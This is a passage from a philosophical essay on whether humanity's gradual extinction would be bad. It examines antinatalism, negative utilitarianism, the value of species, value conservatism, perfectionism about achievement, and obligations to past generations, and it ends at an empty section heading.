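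Benatar relies on the decomposition principle. He treats the pain in (5, −1) as bad and the pleasure as neutral, and infers that the whole life is worse than nothing. To keep this inference, he would apparently have to deny that suffering a little now for greater happiness later can ever be better for someone. For example, a climber who puts up with cold hands for the view from the summit would always be making a mistake.

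Benatar could perhaps answer that pleasure counts in favour of a life when we compare it with another life, but not when we compare it with never existing. Then (5, −1) could be better than (1, 1) but still worse than never existing. However, "better for Ben" would no longer be transitive, because never existing would not be better than (1, 1). This is a serious problem, though Frick accepts something similar when he makes the ranking of outcomes depend on the options.

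Even if Benatar's argument works, it counts against the pain in future lives rather than against the survival of the species. His own account of painless lives gives him no objection to creating people who would never suffer. If our descendants learned to remove all pain from human life, their continued existence would be neutral for them. But he also argues that most lives are far worse than people think, and Mogensen's examples don't affect that claim.

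### Negative utilitarianism and Smart's weapon

Negative utilitarianism is the view that less suffering is always better. Others found it in Karl Popper's remark that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", though Popper later disowned the theory. The procreation asymmetry treats happy lives differently from miserable ones, but a negative utilitarian counts every pain, including the pains in happy lives. A negative utilitarian will therefore deny that (5, −1) is better than (1, 1), so Mogensen's test has no force against this view. Happiness also can't cancel suffering the way it can under greedy neutrality, because under negative utilitarianism it really does add nothing.

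In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive would suffer at least a little if they went on living, so negative utilitarianism seems to imply that using the weapon would be better. Smart took this as a reason to reject the theory.

Mogensen's reply about other animals applies here, because the weapon kills only humans. A negative utilitarian might hope that humans survive long enough to learn how to help wild animals. Smart partly anticipated the point, since he called the person who used the weapon a "world-exploder" and the saviour of the animals too.

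Smart's example also makes negative utilitarianism look bad partly because it involves killing everybody. Much of the horror disappears if all humans and other animals instead peacefully stop reproducing, but the objection remains. Suppose ten billion people would otherwise have lived in bliss, except that each would have stubbed a toe once. Negative utilitarianism still ranks the empty world above theirs. Even someone very worried about extreme suffering can find this impossible to believe.

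### New people and new inequalities

Egalitarians might favour an empty future for a different reason, since every new generation seems to add inequalities. Whether that makes things worse depends on how we measure inequality. The table applies three measures to two populations from Arrhenius. The first has one person at welfare level 10 and one at 20, and the second has one person at 10 and 999 at 20.

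| Measure | 10 and 20 | 10 and 999 people at 20 | Better for equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the differences between pairs | 10 | 9,990 | Smaller population |
| Gini coefficient | 0.167 | 0.0005 | Larger population |
| Equal pairs minus unequal pairs | −1 | 497,502 | Larger population |

The Gini coefficient divides the sum of the differences in welfare between people by average welfare and by the square of the population size, so a single badly-off person has little effect in a large population. The last measure is a simple version of the view that equal relationships have positive value.

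But survival can reduce equality on either of the last two measures. In the earlier example, 100 people had lived at 6 and survival would add 50 people at 4. The Gini coefficient then rises from 0 to 0.083, and the balance of equal over unequal pairs falls from 4,950 to 1,175. Survival makes equality worse on all three measures because the newcomers are worse off than everyone before them. If the 50 newcomers were also at 6, the first two measures would stay at zero and the balance of equal pairs would rise to 11,175. So an egalitarian needs to know both how to measure inequality and how evenly welfare will be distributed in the future.

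Parfit instead denies that adding someone with a life worth living makes inequality worse, even if that person is worse off than everyone else. On this view, inequality is bad only when both the better-off and the worse-off would have existed anyway. The 50 newcomers at 4 would then give an egalitarian no reason to prefer extinction.

A less promising idea is that new equal pairs are neutral and greedily cancel the unequal ones. The case for greedy neutrality depends on the fact that a happy life can always be happier. Ben's life could be worth 5 or 6, so adding him can't leave the outcome exactly as good as before in both cases. But two people who are equally well off can't become more equal, so there is no similar reason to think that an equal pair would cancel anything. Counting animals probably doesn't help the case for survival either, because the gap between a fortunate human and a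 mouse may be far larger than any gap between humans, and human extinction would end all such gaps.

Mogensen suggests that justice may work in the same way. If justice matters only as the absence of injustice, a longer history will contain more injustice and be worse in that respect. Egalitarians usually allow welfare to outweigh equality, but political philosophers often give justice a much higher priority. John Rawls wrote that an injustice is tolerable only when it prevents a greater one. But Rawls was writing about how institutions should treat the people living under them. Someone can give justice that kind of priority without thinking an empty world is better than a populated one.

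## Deciding whether a species has value beyond its members

Even if unborn people lose nothing, the end of humanity could be a loss if the species itself was worth keeping. Many people think this way about tigers. They would regret the death of the last tiger much more than the death of an ordinary tiger, and they don't think unborn tigers are missing out. Whether this regret makes sense depends partly on what a species is.

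### Kinds, lineages and scattered individuals

One traditional view treats a species as a kind, like gold. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it came from. On this view, any animal with the right traits would be a tiger, even if it had evolved on another planet. Evolution makes this view hard to defend, because the members of a species vary and their typical traits change over time.

Many biologists therefore define a species by ancestry, as a lineage of populations that descend from one another and stay separate from other lineages. In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is an individual, a single thing with a beginning and an end. On their view, the parts of an individual can be scattered, and each tiger is part of its species much as each island is part of Indonesia.

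Suppose geneticists bred birds exactly like dodos. If the dodo is a kind, it has come back. If it is an individual, the new birds seem more like a perfect copy of a destroyed painting. If it is a lineage, it has come back only if copying a dead animal's DNA counts as descent.

If a species is a kind, it can't have interests, because nothing can go well or badly for an abstract category. If it is a lineage or an individual, it can grow, shrink and end, but so can a glacier, and glaciers have no interests. Tigers don't work together to keep their species going the way a tiger's organs work together to keep it alive. When a male lion takes over a pride, he often kills cubs that another male fathered, which helps him leave more offspring but does nothing for lions as a species.

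A thing without interests may still have final value, which is value for its own sake. A painting has no interests, yet many people think it would be wrong to burn a great one even if nobody would ever look at it again. Mogensen mentions views on which species and ecosystems also have final value. So showing that species lack interests doesn't show that they lack final value.

### Rolston's case and Sandler's doubts

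The usual reason for saving species is that people may need them for medicines or healthy ecosystems. But Rolston (1994), in *Our duties to endangered species*, points out that many endangered species are of no use as a resource. If only human benefits counted, we could let most of these species go extinct.

The American philosopher Holmes Rolston thinks that we also have duties to the species themselves. His 1985 article *Duties to endangered species* describes a species as a form of life that each organism inherits, lives out and passes on. This form normally survives the deaths of individuals because the young carry it on, but extinction ends it. For Rolston, the wrong lies in "stopping the historical flow in which the vitality of life is laid." This would explain why shooting the last ten tigers seems worse than shooting ten out of several thousand.

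According to an article from IAI, a philosophy website, the most compelling reason to care about extinctions is concern for individual animals, which usually suffer a great deal while their species declines. About 99.9% of all species that ever existed have already died out, and in the article's view it isn't clear why a diversity of species is valuable. This is close to an equivalence view about tigers, and it implies that shooting the last ten tigers is no worse than shooting any other ten, unless their loss harms other animals or people.

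Smith, in *The Intrinsic Value of Endangered Species*, bases a species' value on its ability to flourish, by which he means that its organisms keep reproducing successfully and it avoids extinction. The guinea worm, a parasite that grows up to a metre long inside people and comes out through the skin, can flourish in this sense. Smith could say that human suffering outweighs the worm's intrinsic value, but eradicating it would then still involve some loss, and hardly anyone thinks it would. This suggests that people don't value species merely for being able to continue.

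Ronald Sandler is more sceptical. In *The Ethics of Species*, he distinguishes objective final value, which a thing has in itself whatever anyone thinks of it, from subjective final value, which it has if people value it for its own sake. He denies that species have objective final value, whether based on their interests or on their natural history. A long history does seem a poor reason by itself, since the guinea worm's ancestry goes back as far as the tiger's. Sandler accepts that some species have considerable subjective value, but he thinks most don't. As the climate changes, he would often let ecosystems rearrange themselves instead of trying to preserve every species, though he still supports protecting wilderness.

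On Sandler's account, an undiscovered beetle species has no final value, while humanity has a great deal because so many people want it to continue. But in Vinding's childless world everyone is content for the species to end, so humanity would lose this value unless our own attitudes to that world also count.

### A species that evolves into another

Suppose the beaks of a finch species grow slightly larger over 500,000 years, until biologists classify the birds as a new species. Every generation breeds successfully, and the population never splits or shrinks. If a species is a kind, the old finch has gone extinct. If it is a lineage, arguably nothing has ended and biologists have only changed the label. If it is an individual, we have to decide whether it can survive such a change, as a caterpillar survives becoming a moth.

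Rolston's argument gives no reason to regret the old species' disappearance, because its lineage continued. Smith's two signs of flourishing conflict here, since the organisms kept reproducing but the old species went extinct, at least in name. For Sandler, whether the loss is regrettable depends on whether people valued the small-beaked birds for their own sake.

Most people would find it much sadder if the finches had left no descendants. This suggests they care more about the lineage than about the exact species, much as Finneron-Burns suggested about humans.

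A surviving lineage doesn't always preserve what people value in a species. If tigers evolved over millions of years into blind, sluggish scavengers, the lineage would continue without most of what people admire in tigers. The same is true of humans in Finneron-Burns's case of a virus that destroys reason and complex language.

### Frick's argument for humanity's survival

Johann Frick's argument in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) begins with such abilities:

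1. Humanity has final value because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities.
2. The right response to a thing with final value includes wanting it to go on existing.
3. So we have reason to ensure that humanity survives.

Frick compares humanity's value to that of natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. His second step is quite plausible for cultures. Someone who claims to treasure the Welsh language but doesn't care whether anyone will speak it in fifty years doesn't seem to treasure it much.

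The man can want Welsh to survive without wanting as many Welsh speakers as possible. Likewise, Frick's argument supports humanity's survival but not ever larger numbers of people. On the total view, a world of eight billion people is eight times as good as a world of one billion equally happy people with an equally long history, but for Frick, humanity survives equally in both. Mogensen counts this in favour of the argument, because most people want humanity to continue far into the future but don't want to maximise the population at any given time.

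If the decline at 1.4 children per woman stopped after two centuries, with about 540 million people left, humanity would have lost none of the value that concerns Frick, as long as a population that size could still sustain science, the arts and moral life. His argument therefore gives a reason to stop the decline before extinction, but little reason to reverse it now unless waiting would make reversal harder.

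One might object that these capacities belong to individual people and not to humanity. If so, each person has great value, but that gives us no more reason to create new people than the value of paintings gives us to paint more. However, some of these capacities seem collective, since no one could develop a language or do particle physics without other people, many of them long dead.

Frick thinks that humanity's value gives us a reason to ensure that it flourishes, not that it "grimly soldiers on". He says that if our descendants' lives were not worth living, the reason to ensure humanity's survival would presumably lose its force, or other reasons would outweigh it.

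### Cohen's bias towards what exists

Frick's argument draws on a kind of conservatism about value defended by the political philosopher G. A. Cohen. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) supports a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly finer one values the old statue only for the beauty it contains. Cohen thinks we should care about the statue itself, not just about the amount of beauty in the world.

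Cohen distinguishes between valuing a thing for itself, which he calls particular valuing, and valuing it as one's own, which he calls personal valuing. Someone can value a cathedral as the particular valuable thing it is without having any special connection to it. A woman who keeps her grandfather's scratched watch may value it because it was his, and a stranger has no such reason to keep it. Cohen also thinks we should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything to our wishes.

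Humans could value humanity both because it is theirs and as a particular thing that is valuable in itself. If they value it only because it is theirs, visitors from another planet would have no reason to save it. Whether such partiality is legitimate is a separate question. Particular valuing would give the visitors a reason too. It would also count against the contented people of the childless world. They may have no personal attachment to humanity's future, but they could still be letting something valuable end, like citizens who let a cathedral collapse because it bores them.

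Unlike a statue, which survives if people leave it alone, humanity survives only if people keep creating new members. A conservative who cared about each existing person could want everyone alive to have a long life and still not object to childlessness. Cohen's idea gives people a reason to have children only if humanity itself is the existing thing to preserve. This makes sense if a species is a lineage or an individual, but much less sense if it is a kind, because a kind isn't a particular thing that anyone could damage or save.

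The bias can be outweighed. In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the collection that contains Cohen's paper, Bader (2013) states the bias as a rule that we should replace x with y only if y is better by more than the particular value of x. If the old statue is worth 100 and its particular value is 20, we should keep it when the alternative is worth 110 but replace it with one worth 125.

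Bader shows that this can lead to odd results. Suppose someone wrongly replaces the old statue with the one worth 110. The new statue exists, so it has a particular value too. If that is also 20, we should no longer replace it with the statue worth 125, which is only 15 better, although we should have made that statue at the start. Bader suggests we should instead respect the status of existing things without assigning them extra value.

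This puzzle is about replacement, so it matters less if nothing takes humanity's place. But the conservative bias could also matter if many contented wild animals lived where people used to. Their lives might be worth as much in total as ours, but a conservative would still regret the replacement.

Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as a source of final value. A new statue lacks the old one's past, so it may be less valuable than it looks. Humanity has a long history, so a consequentialist could count its loss as bad without any special bias toward what already exists. Mogensen likewise sees no obstacle to ranking outcomes partly by how long valuable things last.

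### Whether humanity has a proper end

Some valuable things don't seem to call for preservation. Nebel's *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021) gives the examples of sandcastles and chalk drawings. We might be sorry when the tide washes a sandcastle away, but we have no reason to make it last forever. Cohen, who argued for preserving valuable things, made an exception for bonfires and shooting stars because it is in their nature to disappear. Someone who accepts our fading might say the same about humanity, since every species ends eventually.

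Nebel instead proposes that we have reason to preserve a thing when it is worth caring about for its own sake and would benefit from lasting longer. It may be bad for a conversation to stop before it achieves its aim, but not good for it to continue long after that. A person usually benefits from living longer, and Nebel thinks an ecosystem or a friendship can also benefit from surviving.

Humanity seems more like a friendship than a sandcastle. No artist intended it to be temporary, and it has no single aim that, once achieved, would leave nothing to do. Most species die out, but most friendships end too, and it can still be sad when one does. A harder question for this account is whether anything can be good for humanity itself, rather than for people. Someone who thinks only sentient beings can be better or worse off could accept Nebel's principle but deny that it applies to humanity.

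*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) attributes the bias to our attachments to things that are part of our lives. Breaking an attachment is painful, and a person who is always looking for something better never enjoys what she has. This explains well why someone keeps an old house or stays with a husband who isn't the best available. But it gives little reason to preserve humanity if the last people have no attachment to its future. Nebel argues, against a similar view of Scheffler's, that we can have reason to save a great painting or an untouched wilderness that nobody actually values.

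Quigley also discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher O'Brien that separates objecting to an ending from wanting something to last longer. It compares a history in which a valuable thing has always existed but ceases to exist at some moment with one in which it begins at that moment and exists forever after. Someone who prefers the second history can't be objecting to a shorter existence, because the thing exists for an infinite time in both. Quigley suspects that this pure objection to endings is too abstract to explain the loyalty most people feel to what they have. Applied to humanity, the objection would mean that extinction is bad even after the longest possible history. People can object to extinction in the next few centuries without claiming that much.

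### If the future is bad on balance

Mogensen's point that neutral lives might cancel the benefits of survival also applies to humanity's final value, though only for those who accept neutrality about outcomes. Another of his objections doesn't depend on neutrality. Any minimally plausible view must allow that humanity's end would be better if enough future lives would be horrible. A conservative might hope that humanity's value still justifies its survival in milder cases, where the total view only just favours extinction. Mogensen doubts this, because Cohen wants to conserve only things that are valuable on the whole. Cohen doesn't think an unjust social order deserves this kind of loyalty, even if it has some good features. Mogensen thinks that if humanity's future would contain so much suffering that the total view recommends extinction, that is strong evidence that humanity isn't valuable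 on the whole either.

It seems too quick to infer from a bad future that a species isn't worth caring about. A woman with a painful, incurable illness may have a future that is bad on balance, but nobody concludes this about her. Humanity could likewise be worth caring about even if a hotter climate or a run of new diseases made its future bad. If the suffering came from human cruelty, the objection to valuing humanity would be much stronger.

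In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) asks how much value humanity could have beyond the welfare of its members. The extinction he considers can be as gradual as in Vinding's childless world. He contrasts the welfare aggregation view, on which only the number and quality of future lives matter, with additional value views, such as Frick's, on which the existence of humanity itself also matters.

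Extinction is clearly better than a future in which everyone is miserable, and Fanciullo expects defenders of additional value to agree. He also expects them to prefer extinction if every life would fall just short of being worth living, and survival if every life would be barely worth living. He then imagines turning one of these last two futures into the other by changing one life at a time.

Suppose there will be a million future lives, each worth either +1 or −1, and extinction counts as 0. The welfare aggregation view favours survival if more than half the lives are good. If humanity's existence itself adds 1,000 in value, survival is still better with as many as 500,499 bad lives, because the lives then total −998. If it adds 10,000, survival is better with as many as 504,999 bad lives. Fanciullo sees no principled reason to choose one figure over another.

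A defender could say that humanity has additional value only if total welfare isn't negative, which fits what Frick and Scheffler say about flourishing. Fanciullo replies that this value would then decide between survival and extinction only when the good and bad lives balanced exactly, so it would hardly matter.

But how much better survival is could still matter a great deal. If the lives total +10 and humanity adds 1,000, preventing extinction is worth 1,010 instead of 10, and we should be willing to give up far more to prevent it. The real difficulty with this version is how abruptly the value changes. When the lives balance exactly, the future is worth 1,000, but if one good life becomes a bad one, the future's value drops to −2.

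Fanciullo also considers whether a future with slightly more bad lives than good ones might be neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Broome said much the same about the choice Sartre's student faced. But survival will be worse than extinction if enough of the lives are bad, and the defender still can't say how many that takes.

He concedes that none of this shows that additional value views are false. Humanity's value might have a true weight even if we can't find it, and he claims only that our inability to find it should make us suspicious of these views. But the same suspicion applies to his preferred view. Raising the zero level by a thousandth of a point takes 1,000 off the total for a million lives. That is as much as humanity's whole additional value in the first version of the example, and nobody can locate the zero level that precisely. We also have to weigh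 freedom against safety without knowing exactly how much of one makes up for a loss of the other, and few people conclude that only one of them matters.

### Nozick on the Holocaust

In a 1989 passage that Mogensen quotes, the American philosopher Robert Nozick writes that after the Holocaust it would no longer be "a special tragedy" if humankind ended, because the species that committed it "has lost its worthy status." It isn't entirely clear what he means by "special". Mogensen suggests that Nozick may be denying that humanity deserves to be valued as conservatives might value the Grand Canyon or the paintings of Fra Angelico. On this reading, he could still think it terrible for billions of people to die early, but he would see no further loss if the species faded peacefully.

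An obvious reply is that particular people committed the Holocaust, not humanity as a whole. Others were its victims, or risked their lives to hide people from the killers. A child born in 2100 will have had no part in it, so it seems unfair to count it against her.

This reply helps Frick less than it seems to, because he values humanity as a whole. If humanity gets credit for moral insight and scientific achievements such as penicillin, it would be odd to blame only individuals for atrocities such as Auschwitz.

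Frick could answer that humanity's value comes from its capacities, not its record. The capacity for moral thought survived the Holocaust, and people later used it to condemn what had happened. But planning a genocide also takes intelligence and cooperation, and Mogensen adds that we are capable of both profound evil and callous indifference to it. Nozick's argument therefore seems to show that humanity's value is mixed, not that one crime, however terrible, permanently cancelled everything good about the species. If it had, nothing humanity did afterwards, whether further crimes or centuries of decency, could change its value.

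### What humanity does to other species

If species in general have final value, humanity threatens many things that have it. Mogensen cites research which found that extinction rates among mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians over the past 500 years are at least as high as those behind the five great mass extinctions. Losses could reach a comparable scale in as little as three hundred years. He notes that some writers fear artificial intelligence could one day threaten us as we now threaten other living things. Conservatism is also the most natural basis for objecting to the extinctions humans cause, so a conservative can't easily ignore them when humanity's survival is at stake.

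One reply is that mass extinctions eventually make room for new life. Today's tropical rainforests arose after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, and new plant species are now appearing at unprecedented rates. But as Mogensen says, this is little comfort to conservatives, who want to keep the particular species that already exist. For them, new species would not make up for losing those, just as new paintings by art students would not make up for losing a Vermeer.

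A better reply is that humanity may be worth far more than any other single species. Frick's argument supports this, because no beetle has our intellectual or ethical capacities. Rolston's argument doesn't, because every species is a form of life that its members pass on. Someone who relies on Rolston to defend humanity's survival must therefore explain why one form of life should continue if that means thousands of others die out. Someone who agrees with Sandler that most species have little final value has much less to explain, but can't defend humanity merely by saying that it is a species.

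Fading would reduce the damage, though not immediately. At 1.4 children per woman, humanity would live about a quarter as many person-years over the next three centuries as it would if the population stayed at eight billion. About half of those person-years would fall within the first fifty years, when many endangered species most need protection.

However, most of this benefit doesn't require humanity to disappear. A population that fell to a few hundred million and stayed there would need much less land, and it could still have everything that Frick values in humanity. It could also divert asteroids that would otherwise cause another mass extinction. So someone who wants to conserve both humanity and other species has good reason to welcome a long decline in human numbers, as long as it stops.

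## Weighing achievements and inherited projects

Frick values humanity for its capacities, but a species could keep its capacities for millions of years and do very little with them. Perfectionists care about what people do, and hold that excellence in art, science and other pursuits is good in itself, apart from welfare. To judge a species' fading, a perfectionist has to decide how to add up the excellence of different centuries.

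### What counts as excellence

In *Value Theory*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka (2014) finds that knowledge and achievement both require a match between a mind and the world. In knowledge, a person's belief fits the world, while in achievement, she has made the world fit her goal. Both also come in degrees. Knowing a physical law that explains thousands of observations is worth more than knowing a fact about one pebble, and carrying out a plan that takes years and many smaller steps is worth more than tying a shoelace.

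In earlier work, Hurka developed what Mogensen calls narrow perfectionism, the view that the good is the full development of the capacities central to human nature. This good can conflict with welfare because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes, the most excellent life open to someone may require her to sacrifice well-being. Mogensen's example is Achilles, who could have a short and glorious life at Troy or a long and contented one at home.

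Unlike welfare, this kind of excellence seems unable to fall below zero, because nobody can develop a capacity less than not at all, so even a dull century would score low rather than negative. In a later essay, Hurka also counts vices such as malicious envy as evils. On a broader perfectionism that includes them, a cruel century could make history worse.

### Adding, averaging and counting only the peak

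Suppose a species has lived for four centuries, with achievements worth 4, 6, 10 and 8. It can stop there or continue for three more centuries, which could go in any of three ways.

| History | Achievements by century | Sum | Average | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops now | 4, 6, 10, 8 | 28 | 7 | 10 |
| Declines in comfort | 4, 6, 10, 8, 5, 4, 3 | 40 | 5.7 | 10 |
| Holds steady | 4, 6, 10, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 52 | 7.4 | 10 |
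| Excels late | 4, 6, 10, 8, 3, 3, 12 | 46 | 6.6 | 12 |

In all three cases, the total is higher if the species continues, and it would be even if each extra century were worth only 0.1. This leads to a conclusion similar to the repugnant conclusion. Given enough centuries, a species that produced one passable poem a century would have a higher total than a species that produced all of Bach's music and then died out.

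Judged by the average, going on is better only if the later centuries are worth more than 7 each, so the species should stop rather than decline, even if it would excel late. Hurka thinks a rule like this is at least intelligible for excellence, because many people believe a career in sport or art is better if it ends near its peak. Mogensen suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired to make wine in 1980, after the first two *Godfather* films, *The Conversation* and *Apocalypse Now*. Nobody thinks about pain this way. A mild headache lowers the average pain in a life of agony but doesn't improve that life. *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014) makes the general point that a formal rule can be plausible for one kind of value and not for another.

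The comparison with a career seems weak to me as an argument about a species. A late flop may spoil a director's record because the same person made the earlier films, but a mediocre novelist in 2400 wouldn't affect Jane Austen's record. Coppola could also run his vineyard if he stopped directing, whereas people who are never born can't do something else instead.

As with average welfare, the verdict also depends on how much of the past we count. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, or 3,000 centuries. If the first 2,996 centuries were worth 1 each and the last four had the values in the table, the average so far is 1.008, and the comfortable decline raises it to 1.011. A perfectionist who averages over the whole of history should therefore welcome almost any future with even modest achievements. A score of 1 may be too low for people who invented language and painted caves, so the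 case for stopping depends on how we score the Stone Age.

Even if averaging is right for excellence, Hurka finds it hard to accept for all values taken together, and some versions of averaging imply that killing people who are below average would be best. So someone could think that a comfortable decline would spoil humanity's record and still want it to happen, because the people living through it would be happy.

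Parfit seems to have had the peak in mind when he appealed to the "ideal goods", because he mentioned only their highest achievements, which he placed in future centuries. Mogensen points out that this ranks histories by their best achievements alone, and leaves open whether anyone will ever surpass Shakespeare or Bach. An extra century can't lower the peak, so stopping is never better under this rule. Going on is better only if the best is still to come, which is true of one of the three futures in the table. The three steady centuries at 8 add nothing, which is hard to accept if each contains work almost as good as the best ever made.

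Hurka attributes to Nietzsche a similar rule about societies, which says that everyone else should serve the few most excellent people. *Nietzsche as perfectionist* (2018) disputes this reading on textual grounds, and the rule is unattractive whether or not Nietzsche held it.

If the peak does matter, a fading species has fewer chances to raise it. As a crude model, suppose that every life has the same tiny chance of producing the greatest symphony. In the decline at 1.4 children per woman, about 5.6 billion people follow the eight billion now alive, so the chance that one of them writes a greater symphony than anyone now alive is 5.6 / 13.6, or 41%. If the population stayed at eight billion for a thousand years, there would be about 94 billion births and the chance would be 92%. The model treats composing as pure luck and ignores everything composers learn from one another, but it shows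 why someone with Parfit's concerns could object to fading long before the last person dies.

### Firsts and repetitions

There may be a more general reason to expect decline. According to what Hurka calls the single-peak perfection principle, the first instance of an achievement, such as climbing a mountain or proving a theorem, is worth the most, and the value of repetitions falls towards zero.

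Suppose the first ascent of a mountain is worth 10 and each later one is worth half as much as the one before. The first four ascents are worth 18.75, and all later ones together, however many there are, add at most 1.25. If the number of possible achievements is limited, a long-lived species will eventually repeat itself, and it will then have almost no reason to go on, even if we add up the value of all its achievements. This is a more philosophical version of an old fear about modern life, that comfort and distraction will leave people with nothing to strive for. Mogensen mentions *Brave New World* and the film *WALL-E* as examples of that fear.

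How soon this happens depends on how many achievements are possible. There are about 4 × 10²¹ tunes of twenty notes using twelve pitches, and eight billion people each writing a new one every day would need 1.3 billion years to write them all. But most of these tunes would be awful, and one that differs from "Greensleeves" by a single note is hardly a new achievement. The reply therefore works only if many possible achievements differ in ways worth caring about, which seems quite likely in mathematics but much less likely in mountaineering.

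I doubt that the principle applies to everything perfectionists value. It suits records and discoveries, but a girl who learns calculus develops her mind no less because Newton developed it first. Hurka suggests that loving relationships may be so valuable because they combine enjoyment, knowledge of another person, shared goals and virtue. A marriage can have all of these however many couples have had them before. If excellence means developing human capacities, each generation has to develop them again, and people can achieve a great deal of value without doing anything new.

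### When human nature changes

Defining excellence by human nature causes problems over periods long enough for that nature to change. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, the traveller reaches the year 802,701 and meets the Eloi, small and childlike people whose ancestors made life so easy that intelligence became useless. Mogensen observes that, on narrow perfectionism, this loss doesn't seem regrettable. If the Eloi have evolved a nature without higher faculties, never reading a book doesn't stop them from developing that nature. He finds this hard to believe, and most perfectionists will too.

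If we judged everyone by the nature humans have now, the Eloi would score badly, but descendants with abilities we lack would get no credit for using them. It seems better to value knowledge and achievement directly, whatever the nature of the beings who have them. Hurka suspects that the most plausible perfectionism is a list of separate goods, partly because a person who carries out a complex plan to hurt many people may be exercising human rationality as much as a benefactor does. Such a list can explain what is sad about the Eloi, but it no longer explains why the people on whose excellence the future depends should be human.

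### Debts to the dead

Past achievements often required great sacrifice, which might give the living a different kind of reason to go on. *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* relies on a principle about sacrifice to argue that extinction would wrong our forebears. A woman might make a great sacrifice that duty doesn't require because she reasonably believes it will allow someone else to achieve a greater good. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard hold that the beneficiary wrongs her by failing to promote that good. In their main example, Michael gives part of his liver to a stranger, Jeff, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later.

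Jeff does seem to have let Michael down. It is less clear that a childless generation resembles Jeff, since people who have voted, drunk clean water and read Homer have already used much of what they inherited. Finneron-Burns argues in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that the argument is ambiguous about what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that there is no point at which a sacrifice becomes worthwhile, because it can always become more worthwhile and that is always better.

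Finneron-Burns also denies that we could betray our forebears' trust, because trust requires an agreement and we never made one. If I give my neighbours a million dollars, hoping that they will save it for their children's education, they don't betray me by spending it on a new kitchen. Kaczmarek and Beard think my neighbours do betray me, because I trusted them to respond to moral reasons, including those my sacrifice created, and this trust needs no agreement. But Kaczmarek and Beard think the betrayal may be justified, because giving up the kitchen would also be a sacrifice, and possibly more than I can ask.

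This answer handles the case of people who never accepted the projects of the dead. A general who died to enlarge an empire gives his great-grandchildren no reason to enlarge it further, because his wishes don't bind them. But the answer also means that a past sacrifice can't by itself show that a longer future is good. If further centuries would add nothing of value, they wouldn't make anybody's sacrifice more worthwhile.

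Kaczmarek and Beard assume that a good life is good for the person who gets it, even though never existing would not have been worse for her. They think this explains why we can be grateful to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who disobeyed military orders and kept nuclear weapons from being fired during false alarms. Many of us would never have been born after a nuclear war, so we can't say that the two men made us better off.

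Finneron-Burns calls the assumption unsupported, but Kaczmarek and Beard use it cleverly. Even if the goodness of future lives gives us no moral reason to create them, it can inspire someone to make sacrifices for their sake. If we then let that future disappear, we would wrong an actual person, the one who made the sacrifices. One objection is that this makes duties too easy to create. If a man ruins himself to build half of a railway that nobody had any duty to build, it seems strange that his neighbours should now have a moral reason to build the other half. Kaczmarek and Beard can reply that the reason is real but weak, and that the burden of acting on it will usually outweigh it.

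For fading, the size of the sacrifice matters most. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that nobody can oblige others to sacrifice more than she did. Raising two children is a smaller sacrifice than dying in a war, so this limit alone would allow some of the dead to ask for quite a lot. But they also say that a decisive duty to the past should broadly fit our long-term interests and our idea of a good life. In Vinding's childless world nobody wants children, so a duty to have them could hardly be decisive. The duty has more force where people have fewer children than they want, since honouring the dead would then mostly mean helping the living have the children they already want.

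### Unfinished business

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, doubts that we owe the dead a future but still thinks extinction would interrupt unfinished human projects. The idea comes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. He didn't believe that the happiness of possible people gives us a reason to create them, but in 1978 he felt it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it had been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours were incomplete. Bennett treated this as a personal preference, but Knutzen looks for a reason that other people should accept too.

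Knutzen distinguishes perpetuation-value, the value of keeping something going, from progress-value, the value of bringing a worthwhile project closer to its goal. Scheffler's concern for the things we value is mostly about perpetuation-value. Science has progress-value because it has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature. Knutzen assumes that art has no such goal. Picasso reportedly said after visiting the Lascaux cave that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. On Knutzen's assumption, it can make sense to want people to keep painting, but not to want them to bring painting to completion.

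Moral aims don't give us a reason to keep the species going either. Making sure that nobody goes hungry may be more urgent than launching another space probe, but no one would be hungry after extinction. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason to continue. So of Parfit's three ideal goods, only science clearly counts as an unfinished project.

On this view, progress can be valuable even if it makes nobody better off. Knutzen compares a long future of little cultural activity with a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential. Average welfare is the same in both, and the long future contains more total welfare, but the shorter one seems more meaningful. Someone who cares about unfinished business could therefore sometimes prefer an earlier end, as an averaging perfectionist could.

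Knutzen admits some sympathy for the natural objection that a history of progress might be pointless if it benefits nobody. It would be like people passing lights from hand to hand across a continent to make a pattern that would be beautiful from space, which would be pointless if nobody ever saw it and no one involved gained anything. Knutzen replies that science, unlike the lights, aims at something worth having and gives meaning to the lives of people who take part. This answers the objection for people who want to understand nature, but it is less persuasive for a contented last generation that has lost interest in physics.

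Some people might ask whose project science is. Knutzen concedes that for much of history it belonged to privileged classes in a few cultures, who sometimes pursued it at the expense of other people's worthwhile projects. But he argues that abandoning a project can be a loss even if the project isn't everyone's. That seems right, but it is a much less convincing reason to think anyone has a duty to continue the project. A woman who inherits her father's half-built boat does nothing wrong by selling the timber, though it may be a pity that nobody will ever sail it.

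### Whether the business can be finished

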